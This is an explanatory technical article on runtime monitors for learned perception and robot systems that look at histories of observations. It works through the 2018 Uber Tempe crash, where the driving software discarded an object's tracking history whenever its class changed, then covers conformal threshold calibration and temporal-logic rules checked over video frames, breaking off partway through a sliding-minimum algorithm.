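# Monitoring learned systems over histories of observations

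## What a monitor over histories is, and what a single input cannot show

A runtime monitor is a program that observes a system while it runs and outputs an alarm or a risk score. The alarm may stop a machine, hand control to a person or switch to a simpler backup controller. Safety engineers used such monitors well before machine learning, on systems whose state they could measure and whose hazards they could write down. Learned components are harder to monitor. A neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images learns its behaviour from training data rather than from a written design, and nobody can list in advance the images on which it will fail.

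The monitor also cannot check the network's output against the truth. As Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) explain in the tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, the truth about whether a pedestrian is there is missing at run time, so the monitor has to use indirect evidence. It can compare the output with another sensor, apply known physics, inspect the network's internal activity, or test whether successive outputs are consistent. The last test needs some memory, but much of the rest can run on the present input alone, as many published monitors do.

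In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a network that locates the runway in images for aircraft landing. One compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach. Another compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges with those of the training images to detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. The third looked for unusual values inside the network. The network erred on about 20% of the 2,212 test images, and the three monitors together caught roughly half of those errors. They also rejected images that the network had handled correctly, amounting to 31% of the test set. The monitors evaluated each image in isolation, so the experiment does not show how many of the mistakes a sequence of images would have resolved.

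### Windows and summary states

An observation, $o_t$, is what the monitor receives at one time step, such as a camera frame, a sensor reading or an agent's action. The trace is the sequence of observations up to the present, $o_1, \dots, o_t$. A single-input monitor is a function $m(o_t)$ that maps one observation to a score, while a history-based monitor is a function $M(o_1, \dots, o_t)$ that maps a trace to a score. A single-input monitor is therefore a special case of a history-based monitor that uses only the latest observation. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses the history-based definition, with scores between 0 and 1 that represent risk.

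A trace can grow without limit but memory is finite, so a practical monitor keeps less than the whole trace. It can keep a window, which holds the last $k$ observations in full, or a summary state, which is a fixed-size record $q$ that it updates at each step by a rule $q' = f(q, o)$ and uses to compute the score. A counter of consecutive odd-looking frames is about the smallest useful summary state. Its $f$ adds one if the new frame looks odd and otherwise resets the count to zero. This single integer can record that frames have looked odd for an hour, which a ten-frame window cannot.

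A summary of the history loses whatever its designer did not plan to need, and a small change in the question can change what the summary must keep. One number is enough to track the smallest distance to an obstacle since the start of a drive. It is not enough for the smallest distance over the last 17 frames, because once the old minimum falls outside those frames, the monitor needs the next smallest value and has not kept it. The choice of what to keep also matters for sequential tests, which accumulate weak evidence as it arrives. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026), the monitor works from a summary of the history, and its performance depends on what information that summary carries.

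A monitor can use history even if it takes only one block of numbers at each step. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) feed four consecutive images of a pedestrian crossing into one network. The network runs once per step, but its output depends on all four images, so it is a history-based monitor with a window of four. One version of their system also stores its estimates of seven safety quantities over 17 steps, 119 numbers in all. The team proved that 70 numbers are enough if the operators fix in advance the family of safety rules they may want to check. Similarly, a sensor that calculates speed by comparing successive positions uses history internally.

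### Two traces, one last frame

Suppose two traces end in the same observation, but only one of them warrants an alarm. A single-input monitor receives only the last observation, so it computes the same score for both traces and gives the wrong verdict on one of them, regardless of its training data or network capacity.

How much it matters depends on how often such pairs occur. Suppose a camera measures only the distance to an object ahead, and that among objects at 20 m, 30% are closing in and 70% are receding. At that distance, a rule that never raises an alarm is wrong in 30% of cases, and one that always raises an alarm is wrong in 70%. A rule that raises an alarm at random with probability $p$ is wrong with probability $0.3(1-p) + 0.7p = 0.3 + 0.4p$, which is never below 30%.

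If measurements are exact, adding the previous frame shows which way the object is moving, and the error drops to zero. At ten frames per second, an object that was at 21 m and is now at 20 m is approaching at 10 m/s and is two seconds away, while one that was at 19 m is moving away. Noisy measurements may require more frames. If each reading can be off by up to 1 m, the difference between two readings can be off by up to 2 m. The object moves only 1 m between adjacent frames, so two of them cannot reliably show its direction. Over three intervals it moves 3 m, so four frames are enough, but collecting them takes 0.3 seconds.

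The general version is short. Let $p(o)$ be the probability that the situation is unsafe given the current observation. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the lowest error rate any single-input monitor can reach is

$$\sum_o P(o)\,\min\{p(o),\, 1-p(o)\}.$$

For a history-based monitor, the trace replaces the observation. This cannot increase the result, because the trace contains the observation.

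History does not change the risk estimate when the probability of danger given the whole trace equals the probability given the last entry. If the rule is that a pan must not be hotter than 72°C now, and an accurate thermometer reads the pan, earlier readings are useless. Earlier frames are also useless if the current observation contains accurate position and velocity and nothing else affects what happens next. In other cases, history can improve the estimate without changing any decision. Suppose it shifts the estimated risk from 30% to 20% for some traces and 40% for others. If the alarm threshold is 50%, every verdict stays the same.

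By the same argument, a monitor over histories also has limits. Skurka and colleagues distinguish the trace from the path, which is the sequence of true states the system went through. Two different paths can produce the same trace, and then even a monitor with perfect recall must be wrong about one of them. Under squared error, its best estimate is the average risk over all paths compatible with what it has observed.

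If a fact leaves no trace in any observation, a longer history won't reveal it, and the monitor needs another sensor. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports two robot-arm tasks in which a camera alone was not enough. In the first, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a learned safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. The filter failed in 17 of 20 trials with an ordinary colour camera, but lifted the pan in time in every trial when an infrared camera was added. A history might also have helped here, since the time the pan had spent on the hotplate carries some information about its temperature. In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice, and no series of pictures taken before the pour reveals which. In trials with a full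 bottle, the camera-only model rated a spill unlikely for over half of the movements that went on to cause one. Adding a touch sensor on the finger cut that to a single movement.

### What makes the past matter

In the 20 m example, comparing distance readings reveals speed, direction and acceleration, which a single reading does not show. A lost record of past positions was a factor in the fatal crash of an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

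A monitor may also need a history because some conditions are harmless briefly but dangerous if they last. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) studied robot controllers that learn from human demonstrations, on five tasks such as pushing a chair under a table. These controllers often recover from one unfamiliar camera image, but a series of them tends to cause compounding errors. The team therefore summed a novelty score over a sliding window and compared this with a monitor that judged each moment alone. The latter raised false alarms on most of the successful runs, and its alarms came only slightly earlier.

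Part of that gap may come from the thresholds. For this comparison, Römer and colleagues set a separate threshold for each time step, which does not limit false alarms over a whole run, and a jumpy score has more chances to cross a threshold than a smoothed one. They also chose the window length that scored best on their test tasks. Still, the gap is in the direction one would expect. A second comparison suggests that more memory is not always better. When the monitor accumulated scores from the start of a run, accuracy sometimes rose, but alarms came much later. Failed runs last longer than successful ones, so their totals end up higher, and the monitor was largely detecting how long a run lasted.

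Some rules depend on the order of events. For example, a hospital robot must scan a patient's wristband before it hands over a drug. The traces "scan, hand over" and "hand over, scan" contain the same two events, so a monitor that only counts the events in each trace cannot tell them apart. A monitor that receives only the present event cannot determine whether a handover is allowed. A monitor can check the rule with one bit of summary state, which it sets to 1 at a scan and back to 0 after a handover. Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about sequences.

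### Counting mistakes and delays

The false positive rate is the share of safe cases that raise an alarm. The false negative rate is the share of unsafe cases that raise none. For the coin-tossing rule at 20 m, these rates are $p$ and $1-p$, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best single-frame rule is to raise an alarm at every object at 20 m, which makes the false positive rate there 100%. The extreme case is a monitor that rejects everything. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) notes that such a monitor makes a network safe but worsens its performance.

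The 31% in the runway experiment is a share of all images. The same images make up 39% of those that the network got right, which is the false positive rate. The false negative rate was 52%.

Detection delay is the time between the start of an unsafe condition and the alarm. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a car that misses an object while its perception runs at ten frames per second. The car keeps moving until the monitor reacts, and past some point full braking no longer helps. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 7 m during a delay of five frames. Work on robot arms often reports a different figure. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) records the time step of the first alarm as a fraction of the longest run, averaged over the failures that the monitor caught. This figure measures time from the start of the run rather than from the start of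 the unsafe condition. It means little without the false positive rate, because a monitor that raises an alarm at the first step of every run gets an excellent score.

Some monitors have to warn before anything unsafe has happened. The prediction horizon is how many steps ahead such a monitor must predict a violation. Skurka and colleagues define the risk at horizon $h$ as the probability that the system breaks its safety rule within the next $h$ steps, given what has happened so far. A longer horizon leaves more time to react, but also more time for events that no past observation could have revealed.

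### Setting the threshold on whole runs

Turning a monitor's score into an alarm requires a threshold, but failures are often too rare or too dangerous to collect for choosing one. Conformal calibration sets the threshold using only successful runs. It takes the highest score the monitor gave at any moment in each of $n$ such runs. For a target false positive rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of these $n$ scores.

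With 50 good runs and a 5% target, $51 \times 0.95 = 48.45$, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th smallest run score. If a new good run comes from the same conditions as the 50, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It triggers an alarm only if it takes one of the top two places, which has probability $2/51$, or about 3.9%.

Without the "+1", the false positive rate can exceed the 5% target. With 50 runs, 95% of 50 is 47.5, so the threshold becomes the 48th smallest score and the rate can reach $3/51$, or 5.9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses the uncorrected version and therefore treats its error level as approximate. With the correction, a 5% target needs at least 19 runs. Römer and colleagues had 50 good runs for each simulated task but only 10 for each task on a real robot. With 10 runs, the corrected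 threshold would be the 11th smallest of ten scores, which does not exist.

The unit throughout is the run, for two reasons. First, the argument about ranks requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the items does not change their joint probabilities. Neighbouring frames of one run resemble each other and drift together, so they are not exchangeable, but separate runs can be. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) reduces each run to a single number for this reason. Second, in practice, an operator would count false alarms by run. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for robots that follow language instructions, does the same, counting a false positive whenever an alarm sounds at any time during a successful run. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a run of 100 frames would have only a 0.6% chance of avoiding one.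 Real frames are not independent, so the true chance would be higher, but a 5% rate per frame still guarantees very little about a run.

A monitor certifies less often when its guarantee must cover the whole run. Hoxha and colleagues calibrated the same monitor in two ways, both at the 90% level, and asked it to certify that a robot had kept enough clearance in front over the last five steps. The monitor certified 96.7% of moments when the guarantee covered one randomly chosen moment per run, but only 49.8% when it covered every moment of the run, although the robot had kept enough clearance almost throughout.

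The guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of calibration runs, and about 28% of sets of 50 runs produce a threshold whose long-run false positive rate is above 5%. It no longer holds if lighting, hardware or operators change after calibration. It also bounds only the false positive rate. A monitor whose score never changes would pass calibration and miss every failure, so the false negative rate has to be measured on runs that failed.

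## The 2018 Tempe crash: a tracking history that was discarded

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an automated test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own sensors and driving software. The software was in control, and one employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the timeline and the causes, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software in more detail.

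The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software tracked her until the crash. But it identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Much of the delay came from how the software predicted where objects would go.

### How the software predicted paths

The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. The class usually determined the object's goal. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The software combined the goal with the object's tracking history, the series of positions where it had previously detected the object, to generate several possible paths. It updated these paths with every new detection.

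When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. It then had only the object's latest position and the goal of the new class, and one position is not enough to tell whether someone is walking or standing still. An object in the class "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as static and did not count it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

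The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. If it kept classifying them as pedestrians, it could still predict from their observed velocity that they would cross the road, but it never classified the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling at about 45 mph, or 20.1 m/s. The distances below assume that it held this speed until impact.

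| Seconds before impact | Distance to impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 113 m | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 105 m | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | 84 m | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 78 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 76 to 54 m | Several changes between vehicle and other | Static at each change, otherwise along the left lane |
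| 2.6 | 52 m | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 50 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 30 m | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 24 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The real distances were slightly shorter, because the car was already slowing for a planned right turn and hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB puts the car 107 m away 5.6 seconds before impact and 74 m away 3.9 seconds before.

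Every change of class up to 1.5 seconds before impact reset the prediction to "static", though the woman was walking steadily from left to right. She had just entered the left lane at 3.9 seconds and was partly in the car's lane at 1.5 seconds, so she crossed a lane 4.1 m wide in about 2.4 seconds, at roughly 1.7 m/s. At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around an object it predicted to be static, passing on the right, the side she was walking towards. Within 0.3 seconds that plan no longer worked. The software detected the emergency only when her current position was in the car's path, which a single observation can show.

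Keeping the history might not have been enough. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the class stayed "bicycle", so the software could accumulate about a second of history. It still predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the left lane, apparently because of the lane-following goal attached to that class. The NTSB gives three reasons for the wrong predictions: the software never recognised her as a pedestrian, it dropped the history of objects whose class changed, and it had no goal for people who cross outside a crosswalk. With a full history, the software would at least have had evidence of her sideways movement to weigh against the lane-following goal.

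### One second of waiting

Once the software recognised the emergency, it deliberately held back any planned braking for one second, a period called "action suppression". Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³ (jerk). During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The human operator could also take over, but the software didn't alert them when the period began.

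Uber told investigators that it added action suppression because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. Needless hard braking has its own risks. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB does not attribute these collisions to false alarms.

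In Tempe, the one-second delay lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, during which the car covered about 20 of the remaining 24 m. The software then calculated that the braking it was allowed to use still could not prevent the crash. It was designed not to brake hard just to make an impact less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

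How early would the car have had to brake? Suppose that it travels at a constant 45 mph, that the brakes reach 7 m/s² instantly and that it must stop before the point of impact. The stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{(20.1\ \text{m/s})^2}{2 \times 7\ \text{m/s}^2} \approx 29\ \text{m}.$$

That puts the last chance to brake about 1.4 seconds before impact. But the jerk limit prevented braking from starting at full strength. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and the car covers 26 m in that time. It needs another 16 to 17 m to stop, for a total of about 42 m. This moves the last chance back to 2.1 seconds before impact. Neither figure allows for computing time or brake delay.

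By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop within its limits. On the same assumptions, braking at once would still have cut the impact speed from 45 mph to about 36 mph under the 5 m/s³ jerk limit, or to about 24 mph under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later. Slowing down would also have given the woman more time to walk clear. Volvo simulated the crash with the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving. In the simulation, which assumed ideal sensors, braking from 1.4 seconds before impact avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

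Waiting to confirm a hazard is a reasonable way to reduce false alarms, and many history-based monitors do something similar, but how much harm the delay can do depends on when it happens. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that already required more braking than the software was permitted to apply, so an obstacle that stayed in the car's path would be even harder to avoid after a one-second wait. Waiting could help only if the hazard was false or moved away, or if the operator stepped in. In Tempe, the software had 4.4 seconds of observations before the emergency, made little use of them, and then spent most of the remaining time collecting more.

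### A check that counts class changes

The discarded tracking history was the driving system's own. Uber's car had no separate monitor for unstable object classifications, so the account below is a reconstruction from the published log.

A simple class-change check would keep a small summary state for each physical object: its last position, its last class and the times of its recent class changes. At each step it would:

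1. match the new detection to an existing track by position, regardless of class;
2. record the time if the class differs from the last one;
3. delete changes more than two seconds old;
4. raise an alarm if three changes remain.

The first step matters most because if the check started a new track whenever the class changed, it would lose the history as the driving software did, and its count would stay at zero.

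On the logged sequence, the timing of the alarm depends on whether the check links the first radar detection to the lidar detections that followed. If it does, the first two changes come 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, and the third comes at about 3.8 seconds, when the alternation began and the car was 76 m away. If the check uses lidar alone, the first change comes at 4.2 seconds and the next two come between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds. The log gives no individual times for the "several" changes in that interval, so the alarm could come as late as 2.7 seconds before impact, when the car was 54 m away.

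That leaves 12 m more than the jerk-limited stopping distance, or about 0.6 seconds of travel. Stopping in 54 m takes an average deceleration of 3.7 m/s², about half the software's limit, and stopping in 76 m takes 2.6 m/s². But if the car had waited one second to confirm the later alarm, it would have had 34 m left, less than the 42 m it needed to stop.

An alarm from this check would mean that the object's classification is unreliable, not that a collision is coming. A parked bicycle whose label keeps changing would also trigger it. A sensible response might be to slow down gently and predict the object's path from its positions alone, rather than brake hard.

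The Tempe log covers one object on one night, which is too little to estimate how often the check would raise an alarm on ordinary roads. That rate is unknown, but labels do change in normal traffic. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside lidar system that classified 47 of 48 objects correctly when judged by each object's most common label. One track still passed through several classes while the system's estimate of the object's size was growing. The researchers suggest adding memory so that the system favours the most probable class over the whole track. This would steady the label but hide the changes that the check counts, so the check should use the labels from before any smoothing.

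*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar check. It cites the Tempe crash as motivation for short programs that flag suspicious outputs, such as an object whose class changes rapidly. One of its default rules allows at most one transition in a window of $T$ seconds, mainly to catch objects that flicker in and out of view. If the same limit applied to class changes, with $T$ set to two seconds, the Tempe log would trigger an alarm at the second change, between 4.2 and 2.7 seconds before impact. A stricter limit would raise the alarm earlier but presumably add false alarms.

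Kang and colleagues wrote each of their checks in at most 60 lines of code. They inspected 50 flagged examples per check and found a real model error in 88% to 100% of them, depending on the check. These results are encouraging, but they cover only cases that raised an alarm, so they don't give a false positive rate. They also don't show how many of the errors would have mattered to a driver. The team left the flicker check out of its driving experiment because the dataset had only two labelled frames per second. At that rate, a monitor in Tempe could have missed the last "other" label, which lasted 0.3 seconds.

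*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) derives a stricter formal rule from the crash, which requires the system to classify an object within one second and then keep that class.

All these checks require the software to keep its track of an object. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes a later crash in which a driverless Cruise taxi struck and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. The taxi's software dropped its track of the pedestrian 2.0 seconds before impact, then classified and tracked the person only intermittently. A counter tied to the dropped track would also have stopped.

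The Tempe crash may also make past observations look more valuable than they usually are. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, trained a monitor to detect when a lidar-based network had missed a road user, using statistics of the network's internal activity. They compared a single frame with a window of four frames spanning 1.5 seconds. With the window, the probability that the monitor scored a frame with a miss higher than a frame without one rose only from 68.6% to 70.4%. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of the frames with misses, the false positive rate fell from 81.8% to 75.9%, which is still far too high for an alarm that stops a car. Uber's software had an easier signal to use, because it had detected the woman and only needed to keep her successive positions together.

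### Other causes, and what Uber changed

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, rather than the lost history, as the probable cause. It attributed this failure to her phone, on which she was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. According to the investigators, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

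The NTSB also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. It attributed all of this to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing. Some months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that Uber's self-driving group had a technical safety team but no safety manager, separate operational safety division or formal safety plan.

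Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with different software. The software now kept all of an object's previous positions when its classification changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber also removed action suppression, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe.

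Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This version combined several changes, so the simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the tracking history. The old rule would also have kept the history if the woman's classification had been correct and stable.

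Another developer has since acquired the group (NTSB, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*). The 2018 prototype is a poor guide to current robotaxis. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's driverless cars were in police-reportable crashes at a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years.

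## Written rules over video frames, and the memory they need

The class-change check for Tempe is a short program for one hazard, and each new hazard would need its own program and bookkeeping. Temporal logic is more general because engineers can use it to write many different rules about order or duration, which existing software can turn into monitors. The form of a rule largely determines how much its monitor must store and how long it must wait before giving a verdict.

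### Always, eventually and since

Temporal logic starts with conditions that are true or false at a single time step, such as "this object is a cyclist". It combines them with "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "not" ($\neg$) and "implies" ($\to$), and adds operators that refer to other time steps. In the table, $\varphi$ and $\psi$ stand for any formula, $t$ is the current frame, and $[a,b]$ is a time bound in frames.

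| Operator | Symbol | True at frame $t$ if |
|---|---|---|
| Always | $\Box_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at every frame from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
| Eventually | $\Diamond_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at one or more frames from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
| Historically | $\blacksquare_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ held at every frame from $t-b$ to $t-a$ |
| Once | $\blacklozenge_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ held at one or more frames from $t-b$ to $t-a$ |
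| Since | $\varphi\ \mathcal{S}\ \psi$ | $\psi$ held at some frame up to $t$, and $\varphi$ has held at every frame after it |
| Previously | $Y\varphi$ | $\varphi$ held at frame $t-1$ |

An operator without a time bound covers the whole future or the whole past. For instance, $\Box$ has no bound in the formula $\Box(\text{pedestrian ahead} \to \Diamond_{[0,15]}\,\text{braking})$, which requires the car to brake within 15 frames whenever a pedestrian is ahead.

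The standard operators need a fixed list of signals, but the number of objects in a video changes from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Hekmatnejad and colleagues date to 2018, handles this by adding a quantifier that covers every object in a frame. It also adds a time variable that stores a frame number so that a later part of the formula can refer to it. A rule can then compare an object's class now with its class three frames later, if a tracker gives the object the same identity number in both frames.

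Fainekos, Yang and Deshmukh (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, give an example. If the detector reports a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, it must keep reporting that object as a cyclist, with confidence above 0.6, for the next five frames. In TQTL the rule is

$$\Box\, x.\,\forall id@x\,\Big[\big(\text{class}(x,id)=\text{cyclist} \wedge \text{conf}(x,id)>0.7\big) \to \Box\, y.\,\big(x\le y\le x+5 \to \text{class}(y,id)=\text{cyclist} \wedge \text{conf}(y,id)>0.6\big)\Big].$$

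Here $x$ stores the frame of the first detection and $y$ the frame of the comparison. The team ran SqueezeDet, a neural object detector, on a driving video from the KITTI dataset and checked its output against the rule. The output violated the rule because SqueezeDet detected no cyclist in frames 84 and 85.

Arizona State University's patent *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles* describes a looser version of the rule that also accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of the cyclist's earlier position. The same output satisfies this version. It still flags a cyclist who vanishes, but it allows the kind of class change that reset the predictions in Tempe.

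Rules like these compare a detector's outputs with one another, so they don't require labelled video. In *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (2019), Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues used TQTL to compare two widely used detectors, SqueezeDet and YOLO. USC Viterbi, the engineering school where several of them worked, reported that most violations came from missed or misclassified objects and that phantom objects were also common. In one case, a detector mistook a cyclist for a pedestrian because the tyre, seen from behind, looked like a thin vertical line. If it had made that mistake in every frame, a rule requiring an object to keep the same class would not have caught it.

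### One rule on ten frames

One odd frame is enough to break the strict cyclist rule. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest relaxing such rules to four frames out of five. Suppose, then, that an object detected with confidence of at least 0.7 must keep its class in at least four of the next five frames. The operators above cannot count, but "at least four of five" is the same as "no two of the five fail". If $m_k$ is true when the object's class $k$ frames from now equals its present class, the rule for each object is

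$$\Box\Big(\text{conf}\ge 0.7 \ \to \bigwedge_{1\le i<j\le 5} (m_i \vee m_j)\Big),$$

with one bracket for each of the ten pairs of frames. Here it is on an invented sequence for one tracked object.

| Frame | Class | Confidence | Next five frames with the same class | Verdict | Certain at frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cyclist | 0.82 | 4 | Satisfied | 6 |
| 2 | Cyclist | 0.75 | 3 | Violated | 7 |
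| 3 | Cyclist | 0.71 | 2 | Violated | 7 |
| 4 | Pedestrian | 0.55 | – | No requirement | 4 |
| 5 | Cyclist | 0.66 | – | No requirement | 5 |
| 6 | Cyclist | 0.78 | At most 3 | Violated | 8 |
| 7 | Pedestrian | 0.55 | – | No requirement | 7 |
| 8 | Pedestrian | 0.64 | – | No requirement | 8 |
| 9 | Cyclist | 0.74 | 1 so far | Open | – |
| 10 | Cyclist | 0.80 | None yet | Open | – |

The first alarm comes at frame 7 because it is the second mismatch within five frames of a confident detection. Frames 4 and 7 have the same class and confidence, so a single-input monitor cannot tell them apart.

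A strict version that allowed no mismatch would have raised the alarm at frame 4. The relaxed version ignores a single flicker but delays the alarm by three frames, or 0.1 seconds at 30 frames per second. Two mismatches are enough for an alarm, so the monitor could reject frame 6 after only two more frames instead of waiting for all five.

### Checking rules while the car drives

The early TQTL work tested recorded video. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) checks rules as frames arrive. Its language extends TQTL with statements about bounding boxes, the rectangles that a detector draws around objects. PerceMon keeps recent frames in a buffer. The number of past frames a rule refers to (the history) and the number of future frames PerceMon must wait for to check it (the horizon) determine the buffer's size.

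The team connected PerceMon to the driving simulator CARLA and tried two rules on the output of YOLO and an object tracker. The first requires that any object detected away from the edges of the image with confidence above 0.8 was also detected in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. It excludes the edges because objects enter and leave the view there. But a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car also appears in the middle of the image, and would break the rule even if the detector worked perfectly.

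The second rule requires an object's bounding boxes in successive frames to overlap by at least 30%, but the published formula is weaker. It only requires the previous frame to contain some object for which "if it is the same object, the boxes overlap" holds. This holds for any different object, because the "if" part is false, so the formula can never fail when the previous frame contains two or more objects. Replacing "some object" with "every object" fixes it. An engineer can find such a mistake by reading the formula, which is an advantage over a learned monitor, but using a formal language does not prevent it.

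Checking either rule took about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects, 14 to 23 with five, and 540 to 630 with ten. Even the longest time is about 2% of the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames per second. But going from five to ten objects, which quadruples the number of pairs, multiplied the time by 27 to 39. The experiment measured only computing time, not how many detector errors the rules would catch or how many false alarms they would raise.

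Hekmatnejad and colleagues later added richer spatial relations in two and three dimensions, so that a rule can require, for example, that every three-dimensional box contain at least one lidar point. The full language is hard to check because it inherits its time variables from an older logic whose checking problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Their tool therefore focuses on a restricted set of formulas that it can check in polynomial time. It works on recorded data and found inconsistent labels in public driving datasets.

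### Rules about the past

A formula that refers only to the past has a very cheap monitor, because the new value of each operator depends only on the current frame and the operator's previous value. Without time bounds, the updates are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{historically } \varphi: &\quad h_t = \varphi_t \wedge h_{t-1}\\
\text{once } \varphi: &\quad o_t = \varphi_t \vee o_{t-1}\\
\varphi \text{ since } \psi: &\quad s_t = \psi_t \vee (\varphi_t \wedge s_{t-1}).
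\end{aligned}
$$

The monitor evaluates the formula from its innermost parts outwards, storing one true-or-false value for each subformula. It needs no old frames and gives its verdict immediately.

The hospital robot's rule requires a scan before each handover, which is written as $\text{handover} \to Y(\neg\text{handover}\ \mathcal{S}\ \text{scan})$. Its summary state is one bit, the stored value of the "since" part. For the trace "scan, handover, handover", the bit is 1, 0, 0. The first handover is allowed because the bit was 1 at the previous step, and the second breaks the rule because the bit had changed to 0 at the first handover.

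*Reelay* (Ulus, 2026) describes software that builds such monitors automatically. The software translates a formula into a graph with one node per operator and merges identical subformulas so that it computes each only once. In tests on logs of about a million messages, the fastest version took 75 to 206 nanoseconds per message, and a Python version took 2 to 4 microseconds.

### Time bounds and the sliding minimum

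A time bound can require more memory. "Once in the last 1,000 frames" needs only one number, the time of the latest frame at which the condition held. "Once between 500 and 1,000 frames ago" needs more, because an occurrence less than 500 frames old does not count yet but will later. The monitor therefore has to keep recent occurrences as well as older ones. It can store a bit for each frame in a buffer or, if the condition rarely changes, just the start and end times of the periods when it held.

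Ulus uses the second method. Raising the time bound from 10 to 1,000 steps left the processing time nearly unchanged.

Many monitors compute a margin instead of true or false. If a robot must stay at least 1 m from obstacles and the nearest one is 1.4 m away, the margin is 0.4 m. "And" and "always" become minimums, "or" and "eventually" become maximums, and a negative result means a violation. A monitor checking "always at least 1 m away over the last 17 frames" therefore needs the minimum of the last 17 distances.

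Recomputing that minimum from scratch takes 17 steps per frame. A monitor can do better with a queue of values that could still become the minimum. At each frame it:

1. deletes the value at the front if it is now outside the window;
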